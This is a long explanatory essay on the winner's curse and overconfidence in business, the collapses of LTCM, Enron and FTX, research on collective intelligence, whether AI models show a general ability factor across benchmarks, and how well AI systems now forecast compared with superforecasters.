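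| Projects compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Looking at more options makes the disappointment worse. Auctions also lead to disappointment, because the bidder who most overestimates what a company is worth tends to win. A disappointing acquisition is therefore poor evidence that the buyer was overconfident. Malmendier and Tate's comparison is better evidence, because other buyers also had to choose among targets and bid against rivals.

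Choosing the best-looking project is still sensible when projects really differ in value. Suppose their true values also have a standard deviation of $20 million. The best-looking of ten will seem about $44 million better than average but actually be about $22 million better, so the company should halve its estimated advantage. The fraction of the estimated advantage to keep is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from the projects' true values, the same rule as in Moore and Healy's model of quiz scores.

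This correction prevents systematic disappointment. Without it, a company will look overconfident even though nobody who made the estimates was biased.

### Promoting the lucky

A firm that promotes people on results will fill its senior posts with risk-takers. Suppose all managers are equally skilled, but a fifth of them take gambles that give their results twice the standard deviation of the cautious managers' results. The firm promotes anyone whose result is at least two of the cautious managers' standard deviations above average. About 2.3% of cautious managers will reach that threshold, compared with 16% of gamblers, so gamblers will make up 64% of those promoted. If the firm applies the same rule again at the next level, they will make up 92%.

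Some of these people know they are gambling, but others take big risks because they don't see them. In a 2008 model by Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, managers who underestimate risk are more likely than realistic ones to become chief executive. Success may then make them even more confident, because people tend to credit themselves for good results and blame bad ones on luck.

A firm can reduce the problem by looking at everyone who took a similar gamble, including those who failed. This is hard when assessing chief executives, because people whose gambles failed earlier in their careers usually have less visible jobs.

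### When overconfidence helps

Goel and Thakor's model also implies that some overconfidence in a chief executive is good for shareholders. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each one to take any risk that pays on average, but an executive has only one job and may be too careful. In the earlier example, an executive who demands a 20% return on the last dollar invests only $69 million instead of $100 million. If he also overestimates returns by 20%, the two errors cancel and he invests $100 million. Any more overconfidence than that reduces the company's value.

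Overconfidence in leaders is likely to matter for innovation, because most new ideas fail and a few pay very well. In *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation*, Galasso and Simcoe used Malmendier and Tate's option measure and found that companies with overconfident chief executives got more patents, with each patent weighted by how often later patents cited it. This also held when they compared different executives at the same company. The effect was larger in more competitive industries, as their model had predicted.

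David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh studied a later period and reported in 2012 that companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations for each dollar spent. The advantage appeared only in innovative industries, so an overconfident leader may help a drug company find new medicines but not help a supermarket chain in a similar way.

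Both studies depend on the same disputed way of identifying overconfidence, and boards may choose bold leaders when the company already has promising research. More patents also don't necessarily mean more profit, since a company can spend more on an invention than it earns from it.

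## Do organisations fail when able people lack knowledge of the field?

A lack of expertise can help ruin an organisation, but the famous collapses that people blame on clever outsiders are poor evidence of this. The usual examples are the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the energy company Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's partners were leading experts in their field, and Enron's directors understood accounting. FTX's leaders lacked experience, but they also took their customers' money. Studies that compare many organisations are better evidence, and they give some support to the idea that leaders should know the work.

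### Long-Term Capital Management

The fund opened in 1994. Its partners included veteran bond traders and the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on pricing options. Many of its trades were bets that the prices of similar assets would converge. If one of two nearly identical bonds was slightly cheaper, the fund bought it, borrowed and sold the other, and waited for the gap to close. The profit was tiny relative to the size of each trade, so the fund used borrowed money to make the trades very large.

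This worked well for years. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the fund returned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and a little under 20% in 1997. It then returned $2.7 billion to investors, which left $4.8 billion of capital, but apparently kept its positions the same size. By the end of August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets. That was over $25 for every dollar of even its January capital, so a 4% loss on the assets would have wiped out that capital.

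On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Frightened investors wanted safe assets that were easy to sell, and the gaps the fund had bet on widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month. In September fourteen of the firms it dealt with put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a default, and took 90% of the fund in return.

The fund's risk models assumed that its different markets would mostly move independently. If a fund has n equal positions, each with a standard deviation of σ, and every pair correlates at ρ, the standard deviation of the average result is

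σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 20 positions, the standard deviation of the average monthly result is 0.38σ if ρ is 0.1 and 0.85σ if ρ is 0.7. Suppose results follow a bell curve and the fund can survive a monthly loss of up to 1.14σ, averaged across its positions. It should expect a worse month about once in 62 years at the lower correlation, but about once a year at the higher one. The models also assumed that the fund could sell quickly without driving prices down, which was impossible with positions so large.

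Returning the $2.7 billion left the fund with less capital to absorb its losses. The fund lost $2.5 billion between January and the end of August, which was 52% of its capital. The same loss would have been 33% if the fund had kept the money. The partners already knew enough about finance to see that having less capital increased the risk.

The Working Group found that investors and lenders accepted minimal information from the fund because of the partners' stature, their record and the chance to profit from the relationship. The main limit on the fund's borrowing was therefore the partners' own judgement. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a report by the investigative arm of Congress, also blamed weak credit controls at the banks and brokers that dealt with the fund.

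Some of the losses did come from newer lines of business. In *When Genius Failed* (2000), the journalist Roger Lowenstein puts the fund's losses at about $1.6 billion on interest-rate swaps, which the traders knew well, and about $1.3 billion on bets about stock market volatility. But the volatility bets used options, so it's hard to call the fund's partners outsiders even in that business.

### Enron

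Enron began as a pipeline company, became a trader of energy contracts and then expanded into businesses such as broadband. It went bankrupt in December 2001. In *The Talent Myth* (2002), Malcolm Gladwell blamed its habit of hiring the cleverest graduates and moving them between jobs too fast for anyone to judge their work. His account fits the broadband business fairly well, which lost a great deal of money, but the official investigations were mostly about other matters.

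William Powers, who led an investigation for Enron's board, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2002 that more than 70% of the earnings Enron had reported over 15 months were not real. Enron had already counted gains on some volatile investments as earnings and didn't want to report losses if those investments fell in value. A company can hedge against such losses by paying an outsider to bear them. Enron instead "hedged" with entities called the Raptors, whose main asset was Enron's own stock.

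Suppose a Raptor promises to cover a $500 million loss and holds Enron stock worth $600 million. If the stock loses half its value, the Raptor can pay only $300 million. Even if the stock holds its value, Enron just gets its own stock back. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, controlled the partnership that posed as the outside investor, and he made at least $30 million from such partnerships.

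Designing this took considerable knowledge of accounting, and the directors had enough to question it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) found that they had considerable expertise in accounting, derivatives and complex financing. A former accounting professor chaired the audit committee, which heard in February 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice. The board later approved Fastow's arrangement three times, and apparently no director questioned a rise in revenue from $40 billion to $100 billion in one year.

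The directors told Congress that managers and accountants had given them bad information (CNNMoney, 2002). This was partly true, since Powers found that managers had deliberately hidden an $800 million transfer of stock to the Raptors from the board. But the subcommittee listed more than a dozen warnings that the directors did have. The directors could recall only two votes in many years on which anyone had dissented, and they did not usually meet without management present. Enron's auditor also earned consulting fees from the company.

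Courts treated Enron as a case of fraud. Its former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, was eventually sentenced to 168 months in prison for conspiracy, securities fraud and other offences, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jeffrey K. Skilling*. The Supreme Court had rejected one of the legal theories used against him, but Courthouse News reports that an appeals court found this did not affect his other convictions.

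### FTX

FTX best fits the claim that organisations fail when able people lack knowledge of the field. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had studied physics at MIT and worked for a few years as a trader. He ran the exchange with Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, both software engineers. After the bankruptcy in November 2022, the new management reported that these three controlled nearly everything, although they were "not long out of college" and had no experience of managing risk or running a business, according to The National (2023). Staff used chat messages to request transfers of tens of millions of dollars, and managers approved them with emoji. The new management also reported that Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, often had difficulty understanding its own positions, according to The Block.

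The case for fraud doesn't rest on the account of the new managers, who had reasons to be hard on the old ones because they were trying to recover money for creditors. In November 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty of fraud and conspiracy for diverting billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda, according to the ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*. The FTX Examiner (2024), appointed by the bankruptcy court, concluded that investigators had established the facts of fraud by former employees. At the trial, Wang testified that he had changed the exchange's code so that Alameda could withdraw far more than it had deposited, up to a limit of $65 billion. Ordinary customers had no such privilege, and poor bookkeeping would not have created it.

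Inexperience may still have made the losses larger. With proper accounts, somebody might have noticed earlier how much was missing, and an experienced finance chief might have refused to make the transfers. But some people at FTX did see the problems. According to Kitco's *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (2023), the president of its American business complained to Bankman-Fried and Singh about the lack of a proper management structure and of key staff. His bonus shrank drastically, a company lawyer told him to apologise, and he resigned. FTX also dismissed a different lawyer who had recently raised concerns about Alameda's controls. More experienced staff would have helped only if Bankman-Fried had been unable to overrule them.

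### The argument among effective altruists

Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. His charitable fund had become one of its largest sources of money, so the collapse started an argument about the movement's habits.

Some members blamed a belief that very clever people can enter a field they barely know and do better than those already in it. They thought the movement had recruited too heavily among students and had too few people with experience of management, finance or law. Others said young outsiders had been right before. Many charities had never measured whether their programmes worked, and newcomers who insisted on evidence improved matters.

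Both sides have a point, because a newcomer's doubts are easier to test in health than in accounting. Someone who doubts that a health programme works can run a randomised trial. Many accounting rules, such as keeping customers' money separate, exist because of past frauds, but someone reasoning from first principles may see only the inconvenience. A company that ignores such a rule can also appear to be doing well for years.

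Defenders of the movement also replied that the fraud had deceived professionals. FTX had raised about $2 billion from investors, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia. Many of its employees kept their savings on the exchange. If these people missed the fraud, it seems unfair to expect charities to have caught it.

Critics answered that a venture capital firm makes many risky bets and can afford to lose one, whereas some charities depended on FTX for much of their income. Some people in the movement had also known Bankman-Fried for years, and its leaders had allegedly heard about bad conduct at Alameda in 2018. Even without suspecting fraud, the charities could have prepared for FTX to fail. One participant cited an estimate that 5% of cryptocurrency exchanges fail each year. At that rate, an exchange has a 23% chance of failing within five years, which is reason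 enough for charities not to commit all the donations it has promised before receiving them.

Investors were also deceived, which is a good answer to the charge that the movement should have spotted the fraud. But it is weak evidence about whether FTX would have survived with experienced managers, since the investors didn't run the company. Some members pointed out that FTX was not an effective altruist organisation and that most of its staff had no connection with the movement. Better-run charities would have lost less when FTX collapsed, but they probably couldn't have saved it.

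### Counting the companies that survived

Even if all three collapses had been caused by clever people's ignorance, they couldn't show that such people fail more often than others. That requires counting the successes too. Here is an invented set of companies in which both kinds of leader fail equally often:

| | Clever outsiders | Experienced insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 300 | 700 |
| Failed | 90 | 210 |
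| Failed and became famous | 45 | 21 |

Companies run by outsiders and companies run by insiders both failed 30% of the time. But half of the outsiders' failures became famous, compared with a tenth of the insiders', perhaps because brilliant founders raise more money and make better stories. Someone who knew only the famous failures would find that outsiders ran 68% of them.

Jim Simons, a mathematician, built the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies largely by hiring scientists with no experience of Wall Street, and its main fund became one of the most profitable in history. The fund traded so often that its researchers could quickly learn which ideas worked. Long-Term Capital Management had far more experience of finance, but it lasted less than five years as an independent fund.

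*Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), by Pierre Azoulay and three colleagues, compared 2.7 million company founders using American government records. The founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies were 45 on average when they started them. A 50-year-old founder was nearly twice as likely as a 30-year-old to start one of these companies. Founders who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry as their company were 85% more likely to start one than founders with no experience in that industry.

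This is good evidence against the idea that youth is an advantage, but experience may not explain the whole difference, because older founders usually have more savings and contacts too. The study also measured growth rather than sound management. FTX would have looked very successful by that measure until the month it collapsed.

### Leaders who know the work

Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, has argued that organisations do better when their leaders are experts in the core business. In 2011 she checked whether doctors ran the hospitals in a magazine's rankings of the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher than the others.

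Goodall acknowledged that this does not show that doctors make better leaders. The best hospitals may find it easier to attract eminent doctors, or prefer to appoint them. The rankings also relied partly on hospitals' reputations among specialists, who may rate a hospital more highly if a famous doctor runs it. Since every hospital in the study was already near the top, the result may not apply to ordinary ones.

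Researchers can get better evidence of cause and effect by following leaders as they move between organisations. Katharina Janke, Carol Propper and Raffaella Sadun did this for chief executives of English public hospitals in a 2019 working paper, and found little evidence that changing the chief executive changed how a hospital performed. If chief executives make little difference in general, their medical training can't matter much. But English hospital chiefs tend to leave after a few years and have to follow many central rules, so leaders with more time and freedom might make more difference.

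Immediate bosses may matter more than distant ones. In *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (2017), Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald studied American and British workers, using questions such as whether a supervisor could do the worker's job if necessary. A boss's technical competence was the strongest predictor of job satisfaction they found. Workers they followed over time became more satisfied as their supervisor's competence rose, even if they stayed in the same job.

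Because the study followed the same people over time, its result can't be explained by cheerful workers rating everything highly. But a worker who becomes happier for some other reason may also start to think better of the boss. The study is still stronger evidence of a causal effect than the hospital rankings are, but only of an effect on workers' satisfaction, which can be high even in a company that borrows too much.

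In a 2013 paper, Cláudia Custódio, Miguel Ferreira and Pedro Matos rated chief executives of large American companies by how many positions, companies and industries they had worked in, among other things. They found that generalists earned about 19% more than specialists. This seems to be evidence against the importance of field knowledge, though pay shows what boards are willing to pay for, which may not be what makes a company succeed.

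Their later paper, *Do General Managerial Skills Spur Innovation?* (2019), found that companies with generalist chief executives produced more patents. Innovative companies might prefer to hire generalists, so the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Strict enforcement makes it harder to gain experience at many companies, so executives who had worked where enforcement was weak should have broader experience for reasons unrelated to the company they later ran. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the hospital rankings or the surveys of workers, provided that the laws did not affect later innovation in some other way, such as by changing who became an executive.

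The result contradicts Goodall less than it appears to. These generalists had usually spent decades managing companies in several industries, so they had plenty of expertise. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had little experience either in their field or in managing companies. None of these studies measured leaders' mental ability, so we can't tell from them whether a very able novice would do better than a less able veteran.

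### Do able people make an able group?

An organisation might make up for what its leader doesn't know by putting able people around them. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Anita Woolley and four colleagues tested how much members' ability matters to a group. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on mental tests. A single factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation.

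| | Correlation with collective intelligence |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the cleverest member | 0.19 |
| Average skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 0.26 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Unequal turns at speaking | −0.41 |

Groups in which a few people did most of the talking did worse, though the researchers measured speaking turns in only some of the groups. The share of women seemed to matter largely because women did better on the emotion test.

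The correlation for members' intelligence is low partly because of how the groups were formed. If people join groups of four at random, the groups' average ability varies only half as much as individual ability, because clever and less clever members offset one another. By the formula for range restriction, a correlation of 0.15 among such groups would be about 0.29 if their averages varied as much as individuals do. An employer who hires only very able people could therefore gain more than one would expect from the experiment.

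Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, while equal speaking turns and the share of women made no clear difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data and questioned whether there was a general factor. They argued that groups that made little effort would do badly on every task, which could produce the same correlations.

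*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Woolley and her colleagues, has since pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how well a group worked together predicted that factor better than members' individual skill did. The sample is much larger than Bates and Gupta's, but much of it came from the same research programme, and measures of how well a group works together may partly reflect how able its members are. Able members probably do make a group better, but researchers still dispute by how much.

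These experiments also leave out most of what went wrong at Enron and FTX. The groups were strangers who worked together for a few hours, with no reason to deceive one another and no boss who could punish disagreement. A board of able people may do well on the puzzles used in these experiments and still approve whatever the chief executive proposes.

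## Do AI systems have a general ability?

AI systems show a general factor much like the one psychologists find in people, in that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. The pattern often looks stronger than it does in people, but part of it arises because newer and bigger models are better at nearly everything. Nobody has established that a single underlying ability causes this pattern.

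The evidence is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. To look for a general factor, they analyse the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks, just as psychologists do with people's scores on different tests.

### A worked example

Suppose many models take benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and their scores correlate like this:

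| | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Coding | 0.72 | | 0.56 |
| Knowledge | 0.63 | 0.56 | |

If a single factor explains these correlations, each one is the product of two loadings, where a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor. The loading for maths is therefore

√(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9

By the same method, the loading is 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for knowledge. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for maths, 64% for coding and 49% for knowledge, an average of 65%. One factor can nearly always fit three benchmarks exactly, so testing whether one factor is enough requires more than three.

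Many researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. On the same correlations, this sum captures 76% of it, because it also picks up some of the variation specific to each benchmark. So percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

### Hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac (2024) did the first large study of this kind, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many of the models were near-copies of one another, so the researchers cut the list to 591.

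*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that AI systems' scores on Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests taken by people. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in the AI systems' scores. Ilić and Gignac also found a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

An earlier, smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than a single one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to sets of tests that don't cover enough different abilities.

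The general factor also appears in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

The factor looks weaker when the benchmarks are more varied. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks that included playing games, operating a computer and understanding video. The first component captured only about half the variation in scores, roughly what psychologists find in people. Whether AI models appear to have a stronger general factor than people therefore depends on which benchmarks researchers choose.

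### Is the factor getting weaker?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and has weakened as developers have specialised. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. All 28 correlations among the eight benchmarks with enough data were positive. (One passage links the 28 pairs to six benchmarks, but six make only 15 pairs.)

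| Models released | Benchmarks | Models | Variation captured by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| All periods | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| All periods, after removing the trend over time | 5 | 19 | 77% |

The 64% figure means little, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer himself notes that he can't test it statistically.

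The fall from 92% to 77% is also uncertain. These shares imply average correlations between benchmarks of about 0.90 and 0.71. For any one pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between two groups of seven models would occur by chance about four times in ten. Averaging over ten pairs reduces this uncertainty less than it would if the pairs were independent, because each group's correlations all come from the same seven models.

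Krakauer argues that improvement over time can't explain the fall, because models within a period were released only months apart. But the earlier period lasted about a year, twice as long as the later one, so improvement over time could have created larger differences in quality among its models. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Models near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ, which can weaken correlations in the same way as range restriction. The factor may have weakened, but these data can't establish that it did.

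Krakauer also reports that the benchmarks correlated at −0.24 on average once he had removed the first component, which he takes as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the method would produce a similar figure without any such trade-off. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so removing the component is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Each model's remainders then add up to zero, and if the remainders vary equally across the five benchmarks, their average correlation must be −0.25.

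Competition maths and graduate-level science still had a notable correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding had one of 0.53. These could be real groups of related skills, but when Krakauer tested against shuffled data, no second component was larger than expected by chance.

### Combining benchmarks into one score

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models soon score close to 100% and their scores no longer distinguish them. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A capability index like this one gives an AI model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks.

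The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, and their scores show how much harder the new one is. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the available scores, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%.

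The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract pattern puzzles.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The units are arbitrary, with scores scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. A gain of that size would take a model from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI, but only from 50% to 75% on WeirdML.

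### What one score hides

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so the index assumes one general dimension and can't show that there is one. The assumption is a fair approximation. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. But it cautions that correlations will be higher when a benchmark's scores span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

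A model's score in one field can still differ from its overall score. Epoch publishes separate scores for some fields, and *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with 160 for maths and 155 overall. On maths benchmarks, it performs like a typical model with an overall score of 160. But the separate scores can't show whether maths is improving faster than coding, because Epoch scales each field to match the general index.

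Epoch's principal component analysis also found a weaker second component. Models that scored high on it did well at tasks that involve acting on a computer, but worse at vision and advanced maths. The five highest were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it fits the focus of Claude's developer, Anthropic, on coding and computer tasks.

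### Size, age and ancestry

If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all three. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age. Studies of AI models often mix old and new models, and small and large ones, so their correlations partly reflect differences in age and size. In Krakauer's data, removing the trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

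A model's size may matter as much as its age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. Construct validity means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities, and those capabilities influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. This statistical model fitted the data better than an ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method that estimates capabilities by principal component analysis.

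This is good evidence that size explains part of the factor, but not that it explains all of it. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the factor correlated with the number of parameters at only about 0.6, so size accounted for about 36% of its variation. If larger models do better because size gives them a broader ability, then size is a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation for it, and removing its effect could also remove some of what researchers want to measure.

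Many models are also closely related, because developers often take an existing model and train it a little further. Suppose 591 models come in families of 20, and the general ability of any two models in a family correlates at 0.5. For estimating average ability, they would give only as much information as about 56 unrelated models (591 / (1 + 19 × 0.5)). Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, but related models with different names could have remained.

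Benchmark questions can leak into training data too. A model that has memorised the answers to one benchmark will do unusually well on it, which weakens that benchmark's correlation with the others. But if a developer's training data includes questions from many benchmarks, its models' scores on all of them will rise together and look like general ability. Kearns notes that rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can change a model's performance drastically, which would be surprising if the score measured only mathematical ability.

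### Do people and models find the same tasks hard?

Even a strong general factor in models may not be the same ability as it is in people. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models and small groups of people with tasks that psychologists use to measure basic mental abilities. In one task, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and tries not to reopen a box that can't contain one.

People made most of their mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When the researchers showed them a record of their moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models already had this record, but several scored close to zero on the hard version with images. GPT-5's score on an image version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text, although the text contained no new information.

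Pattern puzzles also gave different results for people and models. People solved about 44% of the text puzzles, and people in an earlier study solved 81% of the image puzzles. Models generally did better with text. Such puzzles are a standard measure of fluid intelligence in people, but the models' scores on the image puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With at most ten models, the true correlation could easily be 0.6. Still, across the box task and a card-sorting task, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to struggle with the same versions as people.

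### One ability or many skills?

Epoch describes two possible reasons why scores on different tasks rise together. A single ability may govern performance on many tasks, so that improving it raises all the scores. Alternatively, developers may work on each skill separately because customers want models that can do everything. Claude's uneven results are weak evidence for separate skills, since concentrating on computer tasks did not make the models exceptional at advanced maths.

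*AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores on six kinds of creative task, and the factor remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid reasoning. This might be because models have a creative ability separate from fluid reasoning, or because some developers put more work into every kind of writing.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence, and define generality as a model's expected performance across the whole range of tasks it may face. This definition doesn't assume a hidden ability or a permanent list of tasks that represent intelligence. They also show that models rank differently on ARC-AGI than they do by human preference, so the model that scores highest on a supposed intelligence test may not be the one people find most useful.

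This is sensible advice for someone choosing a model, but somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them, and a different choice could change the ranking, as it could for Epoch's index. Dhar and colleagues propose a second measure, which rates a model as more general if its successes are concentrated within a narrow range of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder is about eleven times as general as one that solves every task up to difficulty 10. The measure is therefore misleading unless readers also know how hard a task each model can solve.

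Their argument also does not settle whether models have a single underlying ability. In their main example, an engineer designs robots for handball, badminton and polo on the assumption that the sports share one "athletic intelligence", and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But the incompatibility is a premise of the example, and experiments are needed to find out whether the tasks given to AI models conflict in this way.

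Epoch suggests testing models on an unusual task that they could not have been trained on. If a single ability governs performance, models with high general scores should do well on it. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the models' training data.

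## Do more capable AI systems make better forecasts?

More capable AI models make better forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and the best AI systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. But when researchers asked for a range of possible values for something growing fast, such as an epidemic, the more capable models often did worse.

### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with superforecasters, the people who were most accurate in earlier tournaments. Every two weeks the institute sets 500 questions about future events, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data.

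In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe two kinds of question. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400m medley swimming record a month later. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

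Lower Brier scores are better. ForecastBench counts only one of the score's two terms, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer models have answered different ones, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the market gave 70% to something that didn't happen, its Brier score was 0.49. A forecaster who said 60% scored 0.36, which is 0.13 better than the market. On dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty from the scores of models that answered overlapping sets. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them depends entirely on this adjustment.

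### From a clear gap to a near tie

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an adjusted score of 0.131. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, the best of any model in the October 2025 results. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.081. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, though this could plausibly happen any time between December 2025 and January 2028.

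Parity likely came a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These figures don't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, because a noisy comparison can miss a real difference. The institute said the results fitted parity better than a lead for AI.

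Accuracy on yes-or-no questions also rises with general capability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) had models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. Among about 30 models, those ranked higher on Epoch's capability index tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Plain models and forecasting systems

A plain model gets a question and a standard prompt. A forecasting system adds software that takes one or more models through a research process and combines the answers. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) describes two systems that tied for second place behind the superforecasters in January 2026. xAI gave its model search tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news, collected forecasts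 from two models and had another model assess their reasoning.

AI forecasting systems are fast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking one, made by the start-up FutureSearch, whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 16 websites within two minutes and gave a probability of 7% after five. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that plain models were only about six months behind these forecasting systems.

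On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which suggests that its success came mostly from the underlying models, which anyone can pay to use.

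The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, though. The cup also gave the most points to those whose forecasts were the most accurate for the longest time, which favours a system that can keep checking the news. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the start-ups, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

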